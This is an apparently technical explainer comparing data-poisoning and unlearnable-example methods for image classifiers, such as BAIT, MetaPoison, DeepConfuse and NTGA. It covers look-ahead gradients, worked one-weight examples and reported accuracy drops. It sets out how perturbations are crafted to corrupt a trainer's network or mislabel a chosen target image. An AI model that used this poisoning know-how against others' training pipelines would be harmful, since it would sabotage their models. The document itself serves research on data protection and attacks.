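The weights $\theta_c$ belong to a surrogate trained on clean images and then frozen. The function $g$ reassigns the labels so that no class keeps its own. If $g$ maps "dog" to "cat", every dog picture gets a perturbation that makes the surrogate classify it as a cat, but the protector releases it with the label "dog". A new network trained on these pictures learns to associate cat features with the label "dog", so it classifies clean cat pictures as dogs.

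The class-targeted version works especially well when there are many classes. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, a ResNet-18 trained on clean ImageNet pictures, which have 1,000 possible labels, reached 66.56% accuracy. Untargeted perturbations, which only raise the loss for the true label, reduced this to 36.63%, and class-targeted ones reduced it to 1.45%. The proposed explanation is that untargeted perturbations push most pictures towards a small number of classes, so they don't help a network tell the true classes apart. On CIFAR-10, untargeted and class-targeted perturbations were about equally strong, reducing accuracy to 6.25% and 7.25% respectively.

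A class-targeted perturbation that resembles a cat is released with the label "dog". BAIT does the opposite, releasing a pattern that signals "ship" with the label "ship". If that pattern consisted of ordinary ship features, the released data would teach the network the correct association. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* demonstrates this danger with a relabelling experiment, in which training on the perturbed pictures with the labels the surrogate assigned to them, instead of the original ones, raised clean test accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%.

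BAIT's patterns evidently don't have this effect, since accuracy ends up near chance. This is most likely because BAIT's surrogate keeps training on the patterns, so the ship pattern can be any distinctive signal that the surrogate has learned to classify as "ship", even if it doesn't resemble a ship. With a fixed surrogate, the perturbation can only exploit features that the surrogate already uses. One could test this explanation by adding BAIT's patterns to clean images and classifying them with an ordinary network that has never trained on the patterns. If the network often classified images with the ship pattern as "ship", the explanation would be wrong.

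*Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) put a wrong label into a truly nested problem seven years before BAIT. Its method, DeepConfuse, trains a generator alongside a surrogate classifier. The inner problem fits the classifier to perturbed images with their true labels, and the outer problem adjusts the generator to make the classifier do badly on clean images. To update the generator, DeepConfuse simulates one training step of the classifier and measures how the updated classifier performs on clean images. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to about 8/255, accuracy fell from 77.28% to 28.77%.

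In the standard version of DeepConfuse, the outer problem raises the loss for the true label. In a label-specific version, it lowers the loss for a wrong label the protector chooses. Feng and colleagues tested this version on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by trying to make the classifier label every digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. The classifier gave the intended wrong label for 79.7% of the clean test digits and the right label for only 1.48%. However, the perturbation limit was 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255.

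DeepConfuse also produces perturbations that signal their class, although its outer problem never places them on other images. When Feng and colleagues gave the trained CIFAR-10 classifier only the perturbations that the generator had made for test images, it predicted the images' true labels 72.98% of the time. Perturbations can therefore become class signals without BAIT's mismatched images when the network starts from random weights. The argument for using mismatched images depends on pretrained networks, where the perturbation has to compete with features that the network already has.

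*Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (Liu, Wang and Gao, 2024) introduces GUE and describes the protector and trainer as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds as well as possible. The protector leads by choosing a generator, and the trainer follows by fitting a classifier to the perturbed images. Liu, Wang and Gao prove that the game has an equilibrium if the weights lie in a closed and bounded range and the losses are continuous, but the proof does not guarantee that their algorithm will find it.

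The two players have different losses. The trainer minimises ordinary cross-entropy on perturbed images. The protector tries to maximise the following quantity on clean ones:

$$\ell_{\text{GUE}}(x, y) = -\max_{k \neq y}\, \ell(f_\theta(x), k)$$

GUE finds the wrong label with the highest loss and tries to lower that loss. If the picture in the worked example were clean, the losses for "dog" and "ship" would be 2.17 and 3.17, so GUE would work on "ship" first. Once "ship" became more probable than "dog", GUE would switch to "dog". The highest loss among the wrong labels reaches its minimum when the true label has a probability of zero and all the wrong labels are equally probable.

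Liu, Wang and Gao chose this loss because the obvious alternative, maximising cross-entropy for the true label, was unstable. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a protector can keep raising it indefinitely. In their experiments, its gradients were about a hundred times larger than those of the new loss and kept growing. Clipping the gradients controlled their size, but the loss on the perturbed images still did not converge.

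The table sets out where each method uses true and wrong labels.

| Method | How the surrogate trains | What the perturbation step lowers |
|---|---|---|
| EMN | Perturbed images, true labels | Loss for the true label on the perturbed image |
| Class-targeted poisons | Clean images, true labels, then fixed | Loss for a chosen wrong label on the perturbed image |
| DeepConfuse, label-specific | Perturbed images, true labels | Loss for a chosen wrong label on the clean image |
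| GUE | Perturbed images, true labels | Loss for the least probable wrong label on the clean image |
| BAIT | Class $i$ images with pattern $i$, label $i$ | Loss for label $j$ on class $i$ images with pattern $j$ |

DeepConfuse and GUE measure their outer loss on unperturbed images. A perturbation can affect that loss only by changing the trained weights, so both methods have to simulate some training to make any progress. In BAIT, the outer images contain pattern $j$, which also affects the loss directly. BAIT could therefore make some progress even with a fixed surrogate, although it does simulate a training step before each update of the patterns.

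### Are the older methods really bi-level?

Li and colleagues are right that neither EMN nor TUE is bi-level, because both only alternate between two minimisations. They make the objection to TUE in a footnote.

In EMN, the surrogate and the perturbations lower the same loss. Huang, Ma and colleagues themselves note that the two components "optimize the same objective". Nesting then makes no difference. If $L(\delta, \theta)$ is the shared loss and $\theta^*(\delta)$ is the set of weights that minimises it for a given $\delta$, then

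$$\min_\delta L\big(\delta, \theta^*(\delta)\big) = \min_\delta \min_\theta L(\delta, \theta) = \min_\theta \min_\delta L(\delta, \theta)$$

This is an ordinary minimisation over two sets of variables, and alternating between them is a natural way to solve it. Nested notation can make this hard to see. Wang and colleagues, for example, write the standard problem for unlearnable examples in nested form, but both levels use the same loss, the same perturbed images and the true label, so the identity applies there too.

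Both steps of TUE in effect minimise the same sum of two terms, although this is harder to see because the steps are not identical. The surrogate is trained by contrastive learning, which uses no labels and makes the features of two altered copies of the same picture similar. The perturbation step lowers the same contrastive loss plus a second term, which, according to Ren and colleagues, makes perturbations cluster tightly within each class and keeps the clusters far apart. That term contains none of the surrogate's weights, so adding it to the surrogate's loss would not change how the surrogate trains.

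*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) describes REM, which has a third level. To imitate adversarial training, REM first looks for a small additional change to the image that raises the loss. The surrogate and the protective perturbation then both lower this raised loss for the true label, so they share one objective and only the additional change works against them.

In DeepConfuse and GUE, by contrast, the inner and outer problems use different losses on different images, and both methods simulate training before they change the generator. BAIT was therefore not the first unlearnable-example method with a genuine two-level structure. The paper's emphasis on its "formal bi-level structure" could easily make a reader think it was, though the footnote doesn't say so.

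Part of the confusion arises because researchers use the same formula for the protector's goal and for the procedure meant to achieve it. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) places a range of unlearnable-example methods, including EMN and REM, under a single Stackelberg formula in which the leader maximises the loss on separate data. The protector wants to do this, but neither EMN nor REM computes such a loss. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* states the nested problem, then explicitly replaces it with an attack on a fixed network.

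Unlike EMN's two problems, BAIT's can't be merged into one, because the inner problem uses only matched images and the outer problem uses only mismatched ones. Merging them would mean training the surrogate on cat pictures with the ship pattern and the label "ship", which would teach it that the pattern overrides the picture. The trainer's network never sees such examples, so patterns that worked on this surrogate might well fail on the trainer's network. Nesting the problems keeps the surrogate's training realistic while still letting the protector test it on mismatched images.

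### How much of the improvement comes from the wrong label?

Pretraining the surrogate did not make EMN, TUE and REM effective when Li and colleagues reran them on CIFAR-10. The table adds BAIT and two other datasets. It shows the clean test accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 after fine-tuning on the perturbed images. Results for the older methods are given first with their original surrogates and then with pretrained ones.

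| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMN | 61.82% → 59.84% | 55.53% → 45.20% | 37.55% → 32.33% |
| TUE | 82.72% → 82.65% | 55.20% → 55.28% | 41.15% → 47.71% |
| REM | 74.46% → 56.08% | 55.22% → 34.30% | 76.45% → 55.26% |
| BAIT (pretrained surrogate) | 14.40% | 20.77% | 14.37% |

The closest any of the three came to BAIT was REM on CIFAR-100, which was still 13.5 percentage points behind.

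The worked example may explain REM's larger gains. REM's additional change lowers the surrogate's confidence in the true label before the protective perturbation is optimised. If it shifted the logits from 3, 1 and 0 to 1, 2 and 0, for instance, the loss for "cat" would rise from 0.17 to 1.41 and the surrogate would predict "dog". The perturbation would then have a much larger loss to reduce, even with the true label.

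TUE's results are also understandable, because only the clustering term in its objective ties perturbations to labels, and that term doesn't involve the surrogate. Better surrogate weights therefore can't improve that term.

The comparison shows that a pretrained surrogate is not enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong label. BAIT also simulates training before each update, follows a schedule of wrong labels, and uses a generator whose outputs it averages within each class. EMN and REM have no simulated training step, label schedule, or generator, and any of these differences could account for part of the gap. The obvious control would be to run BAIT with $j = i$, so that the outer problem used the true label. Everything else would stay the same except the schedule, which would have no wrong labels to choose from. Li and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

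The pretrained network reached 22.83% on CIFAR-100 when BAIT's patterns came from a surrogate that started from random weights, only slightly more than the 20.77% it reached with a pretrained surrogate. BAIT's advantage on that dataset therefore depends little on the surrogate's pretraining. This result also limits what the worked example can explain, because a surrogate that starts from random weights does not classify the pictures correctly at first.

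The schedule can't explain most of the gap on CIFAR-10 either. With only its first stage, which always picks the most probable wrong label, accuracy was 23.68%, less than half the accuracy under the rerun methods.

Class-wise averaging is a more serious candidate, since a pattern shared by a whole class is easier to learn than thousands of separate ones. But Li and colleagues' EMN figures for randomly initialised networks are identical to the class-wise results that Huang, Ma and colleagues published. If the rerun also used class-wise EMN, sharing a pattern across a class was not enough to overcome pretraining.

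GUE is the closest thing to a control for the generator and the simulated training, because it has both. It also uses wrong labels, but on clean images. With GUE, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 23.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10, fairly close to the result for BAIT, but 54.09% on CIFAR-100 and 39.68% on SVHN. A generator and a nested objective are therefore not enough by themselves. This comparison is confounded too, because GUE makes a separate perturbation for each image and simulates training differently. Still, the mismatched images are the most plausible source of BAIT's advantage, because they are the only ingredient missing from all the weaker methods and they directly penalise a surrogate for relying on the picture.

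## How can a few training steps stand in for full training?

In BAIT's outer problem, a pattern's quality depends on how a surrogate behaves after training on it. Solving this problem exactly would require the protector to retrain the surrogate every time a pattern changes. BAIT simulates one training step instead, and MetaPoison simulates two.

### What the exact gradient costs

To improve a perturbation, the protector needs to know how each of its values affects the fully trained surrogate. A crude method is to change one value slightly, train the surrogate from scratch and measure the outer loss. BAIT's ten patterns for CIFAR-10 contain 30,720 values, so computing one gradient this way would take more than 30,000 training runs. Separate perturbations for all 50,000 training images would contain about 154 million values.

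The chain rule gives the gradient without trying the values one at a time. Let $L_{\text{in}}$ be the loss the surrogate trains on, $L_{\text{out}}$ the outer loss and $\theta^*$ the weights at the end of training. Then

$$\frac{dL_{\text{out}}}{d\delta} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{out}}}{\partial \delta} + \left(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\delta}\right)^{\top} \nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}}$$

The first term is the direct effect of the perturbation, which exists only if the outer loss is computed on perturbed images. The second term is the perturbation's effect through the weights. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) starts from the same two terms. The difficult part is $d\theta^*/d\delta$, which is how the final weights change with each value in the perturbation.

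If training has reached a minimum, the gradient of the inner loss is zero there. It must stay zero when the perturbation changes slightly and the weights settle at the new minimum. Differentiating this condition gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\delta} = -H^{-1} M, \qquad H = \nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{in}}, \qquad M = \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta} \nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per weight. $M$ describes how the perturbation changes the training gradient. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, computing and inverting $H$ takes time that grows with the cube of the number of weights and memory that grows with the square. They experimented with a digit classifier that had just over 450,000 weights, which is small for an image network. Its Hessian would have about 200 billion entries and take up about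 800 gigabytes at four bytes each.

Iterative methods can avoid building the Hessian, but the formula still assumes that the surrogate is very close to a minimum. People usually stop training a deep network well before it gets that close.

Another option is to differentiate through every gradient step of training. Standard software does this by storing the intermediate results of each step. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this would take terabytes even for a toy problem such as MNIST.

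### The gradient after one step

A look-ahead keeps the chain but makes it very short. Starting from the surrogate's current weights $\theta_0$, the protector simulates one training step of size $\alpha$:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\delta, \theta_0)$$

The protector treats $\theta_0$ as a constant, so the perturbation can affect $\theta_1$ only through the training gradient. This gives $d\theta_1/d\delta = -\alpha M_0$, where $M_0$ is $M$ computed at $\theta_0$, and the full gradient becomes

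$$\frac{dL_{\text{out}}}{d\delta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial L_{\text{out}}(\delta, \theta_1)}{\partial \delta}}_{\text{direct}} \; \underbrace{-\;\alpha\, M_0^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}}(\delta, \theta_1)}_{\text{through the weights}}$$

The software no longer has to invert a matrix. It doesn't have to build $M_0$ either, because it can compute the product on the right by differentiating through the steps that compute the training gradient. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that such a backward pass over a backward pass takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

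With a second step, the derivative of the weights becomes

$$\frac{d\theta_2}{d\delta} = (I - \alpha H_1)\frac{d\theta_1}{d\delta} - \alpha M_1$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_1$ and $M_1$ are the matrices at $\theta_1$. The first term carries forward the effect of the first step, and the second adds the effect of training on the perturbation again. Every further step repeats this calculation and needs more memory.

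The main approximation is treating the weights $\theta_0$ as constant. In BAIT, they come from earlier training on earlier versions of the same patterns, but the gradient leaves out this dependence.

### An example with one weight

In a simple example, a model has a single weight $w$ and predicts $wx$ for an input $x$. Its loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$. The starting weight is 0 and the step size is 0.1. The training input is $1 + d$ with label 1, where $d$ is the perturbation. The target in the outer problem is an output of 2 for an input of 1.

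The training gradient at $w = 0$ is $-(1 + d)$, so one step gives

$$w_1 = 0.1\,(1 + d)$$

Without a perturbation, the new weight is 0.1 and the model outputs 0.1, which is 1.9 below the outer target. Increasing $d$ raises the weight at a rate of 0.1. The gradient of the outer loss with respect to $d$ is therefore $-1.9 \times 0.1 = -0.19$, so the protector should increase $d$. The same applies in MetaPoison, where the outer image is unchanged and the perturbation affects the outer loss only through the weights.

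A second look-ahead step strengthens the effect. The weight reaches 0.19, and its derivative is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.17$. The 0.9 is the factor $1 - \alpha H$, and the 0.08 comes from training on the perturbed input a second time. The gradient is now $-1.81 \times 0.17$, or about −0.31.

In BAIT, the outer image carries a perturbation too. If the outer input in the example is also $1 + d$, the prediction after one step is $w_1(1 + d)$, and the gradient at $d = 0$ is

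$$-1.9 \times (0.1 + 0.1) = -0.38$$

One of the two 0.1s is the weight, which multiplies the perturbation in the outer input. This direct effect accounts for −0.19. The other 0.1 is the weight's response to training, which accounts for the remaining −0.19.

The split is even only because of the numbers chosen. With a starting weight of 0.4, the direct part would be about −0.71 and the part through the weights only −0.03. When a model already responds strongly to its input, the perturbation has more direct influence, and in this example the model also has less left to learn from the training input.

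If a programmer treats $w_1$ as a constant when computing the gradient, a MetaPoison-type method would get a gradient of zero and make no progress. A BAIT-type method would still get the direct part of the gradient and could keep improving its patterns.

### How MetaPoison uses the look-ahead

In MetaPoison, Huang and colleagues usually define the outer loss by how far the network is from giving one target image a chosen label. To have a bird classified as a dog, for example, they perturb some of the dog pictures in the training set. They change each pixel value by at most 8/255 and also shift the colours slightly, within a separate limit.

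The attacker doesn't know the trainer's starting weights or the order in which the trainer's network will see the images. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations crafted on one surrogate fitted that surrogate's weights at that moment and failed on new networks. They therefore use 24 surrogates at different stages of training:

1. Train each surrogate for a different number of epochs, so that the group covers training from its beginning to a late stage.
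2. Copy each surrogate's weights and take two gradient steps from the copy, using training data that includes the poisoned images. Measure the outer loss on the target image.
3. Average the 24 losses and differentiate back through both steps to the poisoned images. Update the images and cut back any change that exceeds the limits.
4. Return to the original surrogates and train each one for an ordinary epoch. Give any surrogate that has passed the final epoch new random weights.
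5. Repeat from the second step until the images have had 60 updates.

MetaPoison takes 2 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 5,760 forward and backward passes through a network for each poisoned image. The first 2 is the number of look-ahead steps, and the second accounts for differentiating through them. Shafahi and colleagues reported 12,000 passes for their feature-collision method. Huang and colleagues call the two amounts of computation similar, excluding the one-time pretraining of MetaPoison's surrogates. Crafting 500 poisoned images with MetaPoison took about six hours on one graphics processor.

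Two steps are a tiny part of a training run, which lasted 200 epochs in these experiments. Huang and colleagues argue that the poisoned images only need to push the weights slightly in the right direction at each point in training, because the pushes add up. A test with poisoned frog images and an aeroplane target supports this. Crafting reduced the average loss on the surrogates from about 9 to about 4, but the target changes label only when the loss falls below zero. Two steps on the poisoned images were therefore too few to change the prediction, though many steps could be enough.

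Huang and colleagues also cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from simulating only a few training steps shrinks exponentially as the number of steps grows. The proof doesn't guarantee that the error is already small after two steps. The networks they trained on the finished images are better evidence that a few steps can be enough.

| Aim | Share of training data poisoned | Result |
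|---|---|---|
| Relabel one image, pretrained network with known weights | 0.05% | 100% success |
| Relabel one image, random starting weights | 1% | 40–90% success |
| Relabel one image, Google's AutoML service | 0.5% | Over 15% success |
| Relabel one image, poison spread over all ten classes | 10% | 40–50% success on average |
| Stop one image being recognised as its own class | 10% | 100% (birds), 95% (aeroplanes) |
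| Lower accuracy in general | Two different shares | A few percentage points of added error |

In the relabelling tests, an attack counts as successful only if the target receives the chosen label. The range of 40 to 90% covers several network designs and two pairs of classes. For each combination, Huang and colleagues crafted poison for ten target images and trained six networks per target. ResNet20, a small relative of ResNet-18, labelled the target bird "dog" in 72% of cases. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test because it relies on a network that already computes useful features.

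The poison also works on networks that differ from the surrogates. Images crafted on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other designs. Images crafted on VGG13, an older design, worked much less well on ResNet20. The AutoML experiment was a harder test of transfer, because Google's service hides the network and the training settings from its customers.

The pretrained case resembles the situation BAIT was built for, but it is easier because Huang and colleagues crafted the poison from the exact weights the trainer later started with and had to change the prediction for only one image.

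MetaPoison did worst at causing general damage, which is BAIT's aim. For this test, Huang and colleagues replaced the single target with random batches of held-out images. They suggest that the poisoned images then have to satisfy too many constraints at once. The clean images probably matter too, since they made up most of the training set and still trained the network to classify correctly.

DeepConfuse, which perturbs the whole training set, did a lot of general damage with a look-ahead of only one step. The weak result therefore doesn't rule out using a short look-ahead for general damage when the protector can perturb everything.

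### BAIT's loop

Li and colleagues adapt the look-ahead to a single surrogate, normally a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights. The patterns start at zero. Each iteration then has four parts:

1. **Copy the weights.** The copy lets the protector simulate training without changing the surrogate.
2. **Look ahead.** Train the copy for one step of size 0.1 on matched images, which carry their own class's pattern.
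3. **Update the patterns.** Measure the updated copy's loss on mismatched images, using the pattern's label, and change the patterns to lower it.
4. **Take the real training step.** Discard the copy, return to the surrogate's original weights and train it for one step on matched images with the new patterns.

The surrogate thus takes two steps from the same starting point. The first shows where training on the current patterns would lead, and the surrogate keeps only the second. Li and colleagues run the loop for 90 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, divided equally among the three stages of the label schedule, and for 60 epochs on SVHN.

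The published formula for the third part subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the pattern. The implementation instead has to backpropagate the gradient through the class average to the generator's weights, which Adam updates with a learning rate of 0.001.

A change to the ship pattern could lower the outer loss directly, by using features the copy already associates with ships. It could also lower the loss through the weights, by making the copy rely more on the pattern after the look-ahead step.

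BAIT makes the second kind of progress only if the gradient passes through the look-ahead step. Li and colleagues say that unrolling lets them assess how a current perturbation influences the outer loss after the inner updates, which suggests that the gradient does pass through. But their update formula shows only a gradient with respect to the pattern, evaluated at the updated weights. The formula would look the same if the program treated those weights as constants instead of differentiating through the look-ahead step, and the paper doesn't specify which version the experiments used.

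This detail affects how we explain BAIT's protection, though not the protection measured. If the gradient passes through the training step, BAIT optimises what a step on the patterns will do, as MetaPoison does. If it doesn't, each update only fits the patterns to a copy that is one step ahead of the surrogate. BAIT would still have different inner and outer losses, but it would alternate between them much as EMN alternates between its two minimisations, and the contrast Li and colleagues draw with EMN would be much weaker.

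BAIT also changes how the surrogate trains between updates. In MetaPoison's published algorithm, the surrogates train normally and the poisoned images are used only in the look-ahead. BAIT's surrogate trains on the perturbed images throughout. This difference makes sense because MetaPoison poisons a small share of the data, so the trainer's network will develop much like one trained on clean images, while BAIT perturbs every image the trainer's network will train on.

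### Reversing a longer training run

Back-gradient optimisation, the method of Muñoz-González and colleagues, also replaces full training with a limited number of steps, but uses far more of them. Their experiments simulate between 60 and 200 steps. To save memory, they store only the final weights and reconstruct the earlier ones by running gradient descent backwards:

$$w_{t-1} \approx w_t + \alpha \nabla_w L_{\text{in}}(w_t)$$

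As the algorithm moves back through training, it adds up the perturbation's effect on each step.

Muñoz-González and colleagues say that gradient descent with a fixed step size can be traced back exactly, whereas Engstrom and colleagues say it isn't reversible. The one-weight example supports the second view. The forward step moved the weight from 0 to 0.1. The gradient at 0.1 is −0.9, so the backward step leads to $0.1 - 0.09 = 0.01$ instead of 0. This happens because the backward step uses the gradient at the new weight instead of the gradient at the old weight, which the forward step used. The error is small here but can build up over many steps.

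The method worked well on simple models. On a spam dataset, poisoning 15% of the training data raised the error rate of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%. On MNIST, poisoning less than 6% of the examples nearly doubled the error rate of another linear classifier. In one variant, the outer problem used wrong labels to make the classifier mistake eights for threes, and the error rate on eights rose from about 20% to 50%.

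These attacks had an advantage over clean-label methods because their poisoned examples started as copies of real ones with changed labels. Even so, when Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten poisoned images to 1,000 training images from three classes, the convolutional digit classifier's error rate did not change significantly. The same procedure raised a linear classifier's error rate from 2% to 4.3%. They suggested that deep networks might be more resilient, at least to such a small share of poison.

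MetaPoison later succeeded on deep networks with two simulated training steps, which suggests that the length of the simulation was not the main obstacle. However, its usual task, changing how the network classifies one image, is much easier than raising the overall error rate.

### Matching gradients without taking a step

The look-ahead can be simplified further. For a small step size, the outer loss after one training step is approximately

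$$L_{\text{out}}(\theta_1) \approx L_{\text{out}}(\theta_0) - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}}(\theta_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\delta, \theta_0)$$

The dot product is large when the two gradients point in the same direction. The protector can therefore try to perturb the images so that their training gradient resembles the gradient of the outer loss, an approach called gradient matching. Training a network on these images then also lowers the outer loss.

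In the one-weight example with an untouched outer input, the outer gradient at $w = 0$ is −2 and the training gradient is $-(1 + d)$. Gradient matching gives a gradient of −0.20 with respect to $d$, compared with −0.19 for the look-ahead. They differ because gradient matching leaves out the progress that the step makes towards the outer target.

Gradient matching still has to compute how the perturbation changes the training gradient, so it saves little computation compared with a single look-ahead step, though it saves more compared with simulating many steps. But because it evaluates both gradients at the same weights, it can't capture how one training step changes the effect of the next.

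### Replacing training with a formula

NTGA, short for neural tangent generalization attack, avoids simulating steps by using a formula for the result of training. The formula comes from the theory of extremely wide neural networks. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, explain that the behaviour of such a network during training depends on a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs:

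$$K(x, x') = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_\theta f(x; \theta)^{\top} \nabla_\theta f(x'; \theta)\big]$$

The kernel is large when a training step on one input strongly changes the network's output for the other. For an infinitely wide network, the theory treats it as fixed during training. If the network trains on squared error with very small steps, its average prediction on held-out images after time $t$ is

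$$\bar{f}_t = K_{VD}\, K_{DD}^{-1}\,\big(I - e^{-t K_{DD}}\big)\, Y_D$$

$K_{DD}$ contains the kernel values between pairs of perturbed training images, $K_{VD}$ contains those between held-out and training images, and $Y_D$ contains the training labels. The perturbations appear only inside the kernels. NTGA follows the gradient of this formula to raise the loss on the held-out images, without training a surrogate.

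The model with one weight shows how the formula relates to the look-ahead. Its kernel is the product of the two inputs. For the version with an untouched outer input, the formula gives a gradient of −0.16 after a training time of 0.1, which is equivalent to one step of size 0.1, while the look-ahead gave −0.19. The values differ because the formula describes continuous training and the look-ahead takes a single jump. Unlike the look-ahead, the formula can cover a much longer training time without additional steps.

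The drawback is that the protector optimises against an idealised network. The formula also takes a lot of computation, since the kernel for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has 2.5 billion entries. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe NTGA as the first clean-label method of its kind designed for an unknown model. They report that attacks based on this kernel transfer well between networks, but conclude that several other methods, including EMN and DeepConfuse, protect data better.

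Another limitation is that the kernel describes networks that start from random weights, so it doesn't account for what a network learned from pretraining on ImageNet. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, in which NTGA worked far less well against a pretrained network with frozen early blocks than against a randomly initialised one. A protector could compute a kernel from pretrained weights instead, but a fixed kernel can't represent changes that fine-tuning may make to the network's features.

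### Differentiating through the whole run

Li and colleagues call direct optimisation of their full objective intractable, as Huang and colleagues did in 2020. Engstrom and colleagues have since made it feasible to compute exact gradients through complete training runs, even for models with billions of weights and thousands of training steps. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves the state of training at a few points and reruns the segments between them when it needs the missing states. Because it fixes all the randomness in training, each rerun reproduces the original. If REPLAY split 1,000 steps into ten segments, and kept splitting each segment into ten until it reached single steps, it would need to keep roughly 30 states in memory instead of 1,000, but would run about four training runs' worth of steps.

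Exact gradients for standard training procedures were often infinite and generally didn't help optimisation. Engstrom and colleagues had to modify the network so that small changes to the data had more predictable effects. They replaced one type of pooling layer, moved the normalisation layers and scaled down the final output.

They then let an attacker alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%, to maximise the loss on held-out images. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The strongest earlier method reduced it by less than one percentage point in the same setting. The poison also lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% on a standard network without the modifications.

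This is far more general damage than MetaPoison achieved, but the comparison is weak evidence of the value of exact gradients, because the attacker had much more freedom. Pixels could take any valid value, so the changes didn't have to be faint, and the attack optimised the labels as well as the images. Each update required new training runs, whereas BAIT updates its patterns throughout a single run.

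## When does the look-ahead mislead, and what keeps it stable?

A look-ahead measures how a perturbation affects one surrogate over the next few training steps, but the protector cares about its effect on a different network at the end of a full training run. The measurement can mislead if the surrogate is unrepresentative, or if the effect of a few steps doesn't predict the effect of many. Most direct tests of these problems concern MetaPoison, so conclusions about BAIT's stability are partly inference.

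### Overfitting to one surrogate

MetaPoison uses 24 surrogates because poison crafted on only one overfits to that surrogate's current weights. The outer loss on the surrogate still looks good, so a protector has to train a network from different random weights to detect the overfitting. In Huang and colleagues' tests, poison from a single surrogate was ineffective, and success rose as they added surrogates until it levelled off at about 24.

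Restarting finished surrogates from new random weights, instead of their original ones, raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. Huang and colleagues call the improvement modest but significant, but if each figure comes from 100 independent training runs, the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a 9-point gap could be chance. There is much stronger evidence for using many surrogates than for restarting them this way.

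With both safeguards in place, Huang and colleagues made six sets of 500 poisoned dog pictures targeting the same bird image, each with a different random seed, and trained 300 networks on each set. The spread of outcomes was almost identical across the six sets. Within each set, about half of the networks mislabelled the bird, so most of the remaining randomness came from the trainer's run rather than from crafting. The test covered only one target image.

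Huang and colleagues also found that 500 images drawn from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 crafted as a separate set. The images therefore don't seem to depend on appearing together, since removing nine-tenths of them should otherwise have weakened the rest. The researchers suggest that a larger set is easier to optimise because it has more values to adjust.

### How far ahead to look

In MetaPoison, a single look-ahead step produced clearly weaker poison. Two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve worked slightly better. Huang and colleagues recommend two because additional steps take more computation for little gain.

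In a public review of the submission by Huang and colleagues, one reviewer wrote that two look-ahead steps worked best and that more steps reduced the success rate, and asked why. The published ablation shows no such drop, though the submission may have contained different results. The question is still a good one, because simulating more steps is closer to real training and ought to have helped more than it did.

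The one-weight model from the previous section shows how badly a short look-ahead can go wrong. Its training input is $1 + d$ with label 1, and the protector wants an output of 2 for an unperturbed input of 1. Full training fits the training example exactly, so the final weight is

$$w^* = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

The protector wants a larger weight, so it should decrease $d$. But a look-ahead from a weight of 0 points toward increasing $d$, because a larger input produces a larger training gradient. This speeds up learning at first but leads to a smaller weight in the end.

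The table shows how fast the weight changes with $d$, at $d = 0$, after different numbers of steps of size 0.1. A negative number means the look-ahead gives the right direction.

| Look-ahead steps | Untrained surrogate (weight 0) | Trained surrogate (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | +0.17 | −0.19 |
| 12 | +0.04 | −0.72 |
| 13 | −0.01 | −0.75 |
| Unlimited | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With an untrained surrogate, the look-ahead gives the wrong direction until the thirteenth step, while with a trained one, a single step gives the right direction but only a tenth of the full effect. The surrogate's stage of training can therefore matter more than the length of the look-ahead, which is another reason to use surrogates from several stages.

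### When truncation is safe

The proof that Huang and colleagues cite in support of short look-aheads comes from Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*. In their method, the model trains for its full number of steps, but the software differentiates back through only the last $K$. Suppose the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least some amount $\mu$, like a bowl. For a small enough step size $\alpha$, the error in the gradient is then at most

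$$\frac{(1-\alpha\mu)^K}{\alpha\mu}\; B\; \|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}}\|$$

where $B$ is the largest effect that the perturbation can have on the weights in a single earlier step. The error shrinks exponentially because each later training step pulls the weights back towards the minimum and erases part of what earlier steps did. In the one-weight model, $\alpha\mu$ and $B$ are both 0.1, so the bound is $0.9^K$ times the size of the outer gradient. This is exactly the error in the right-hand column of the table.

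Deep networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, although a version of the theorem requires this shape only near the end of training. Shaban and colleagues experimented with a deep network that recognised handwritten characters. The error shrank exponentially when they penalised the weights for moving away from set central values, but not when they removed the penalty. MetaPoison's default settings have no weight decay, a common penalty of this kind, so the theorem gives limited reassurance there.

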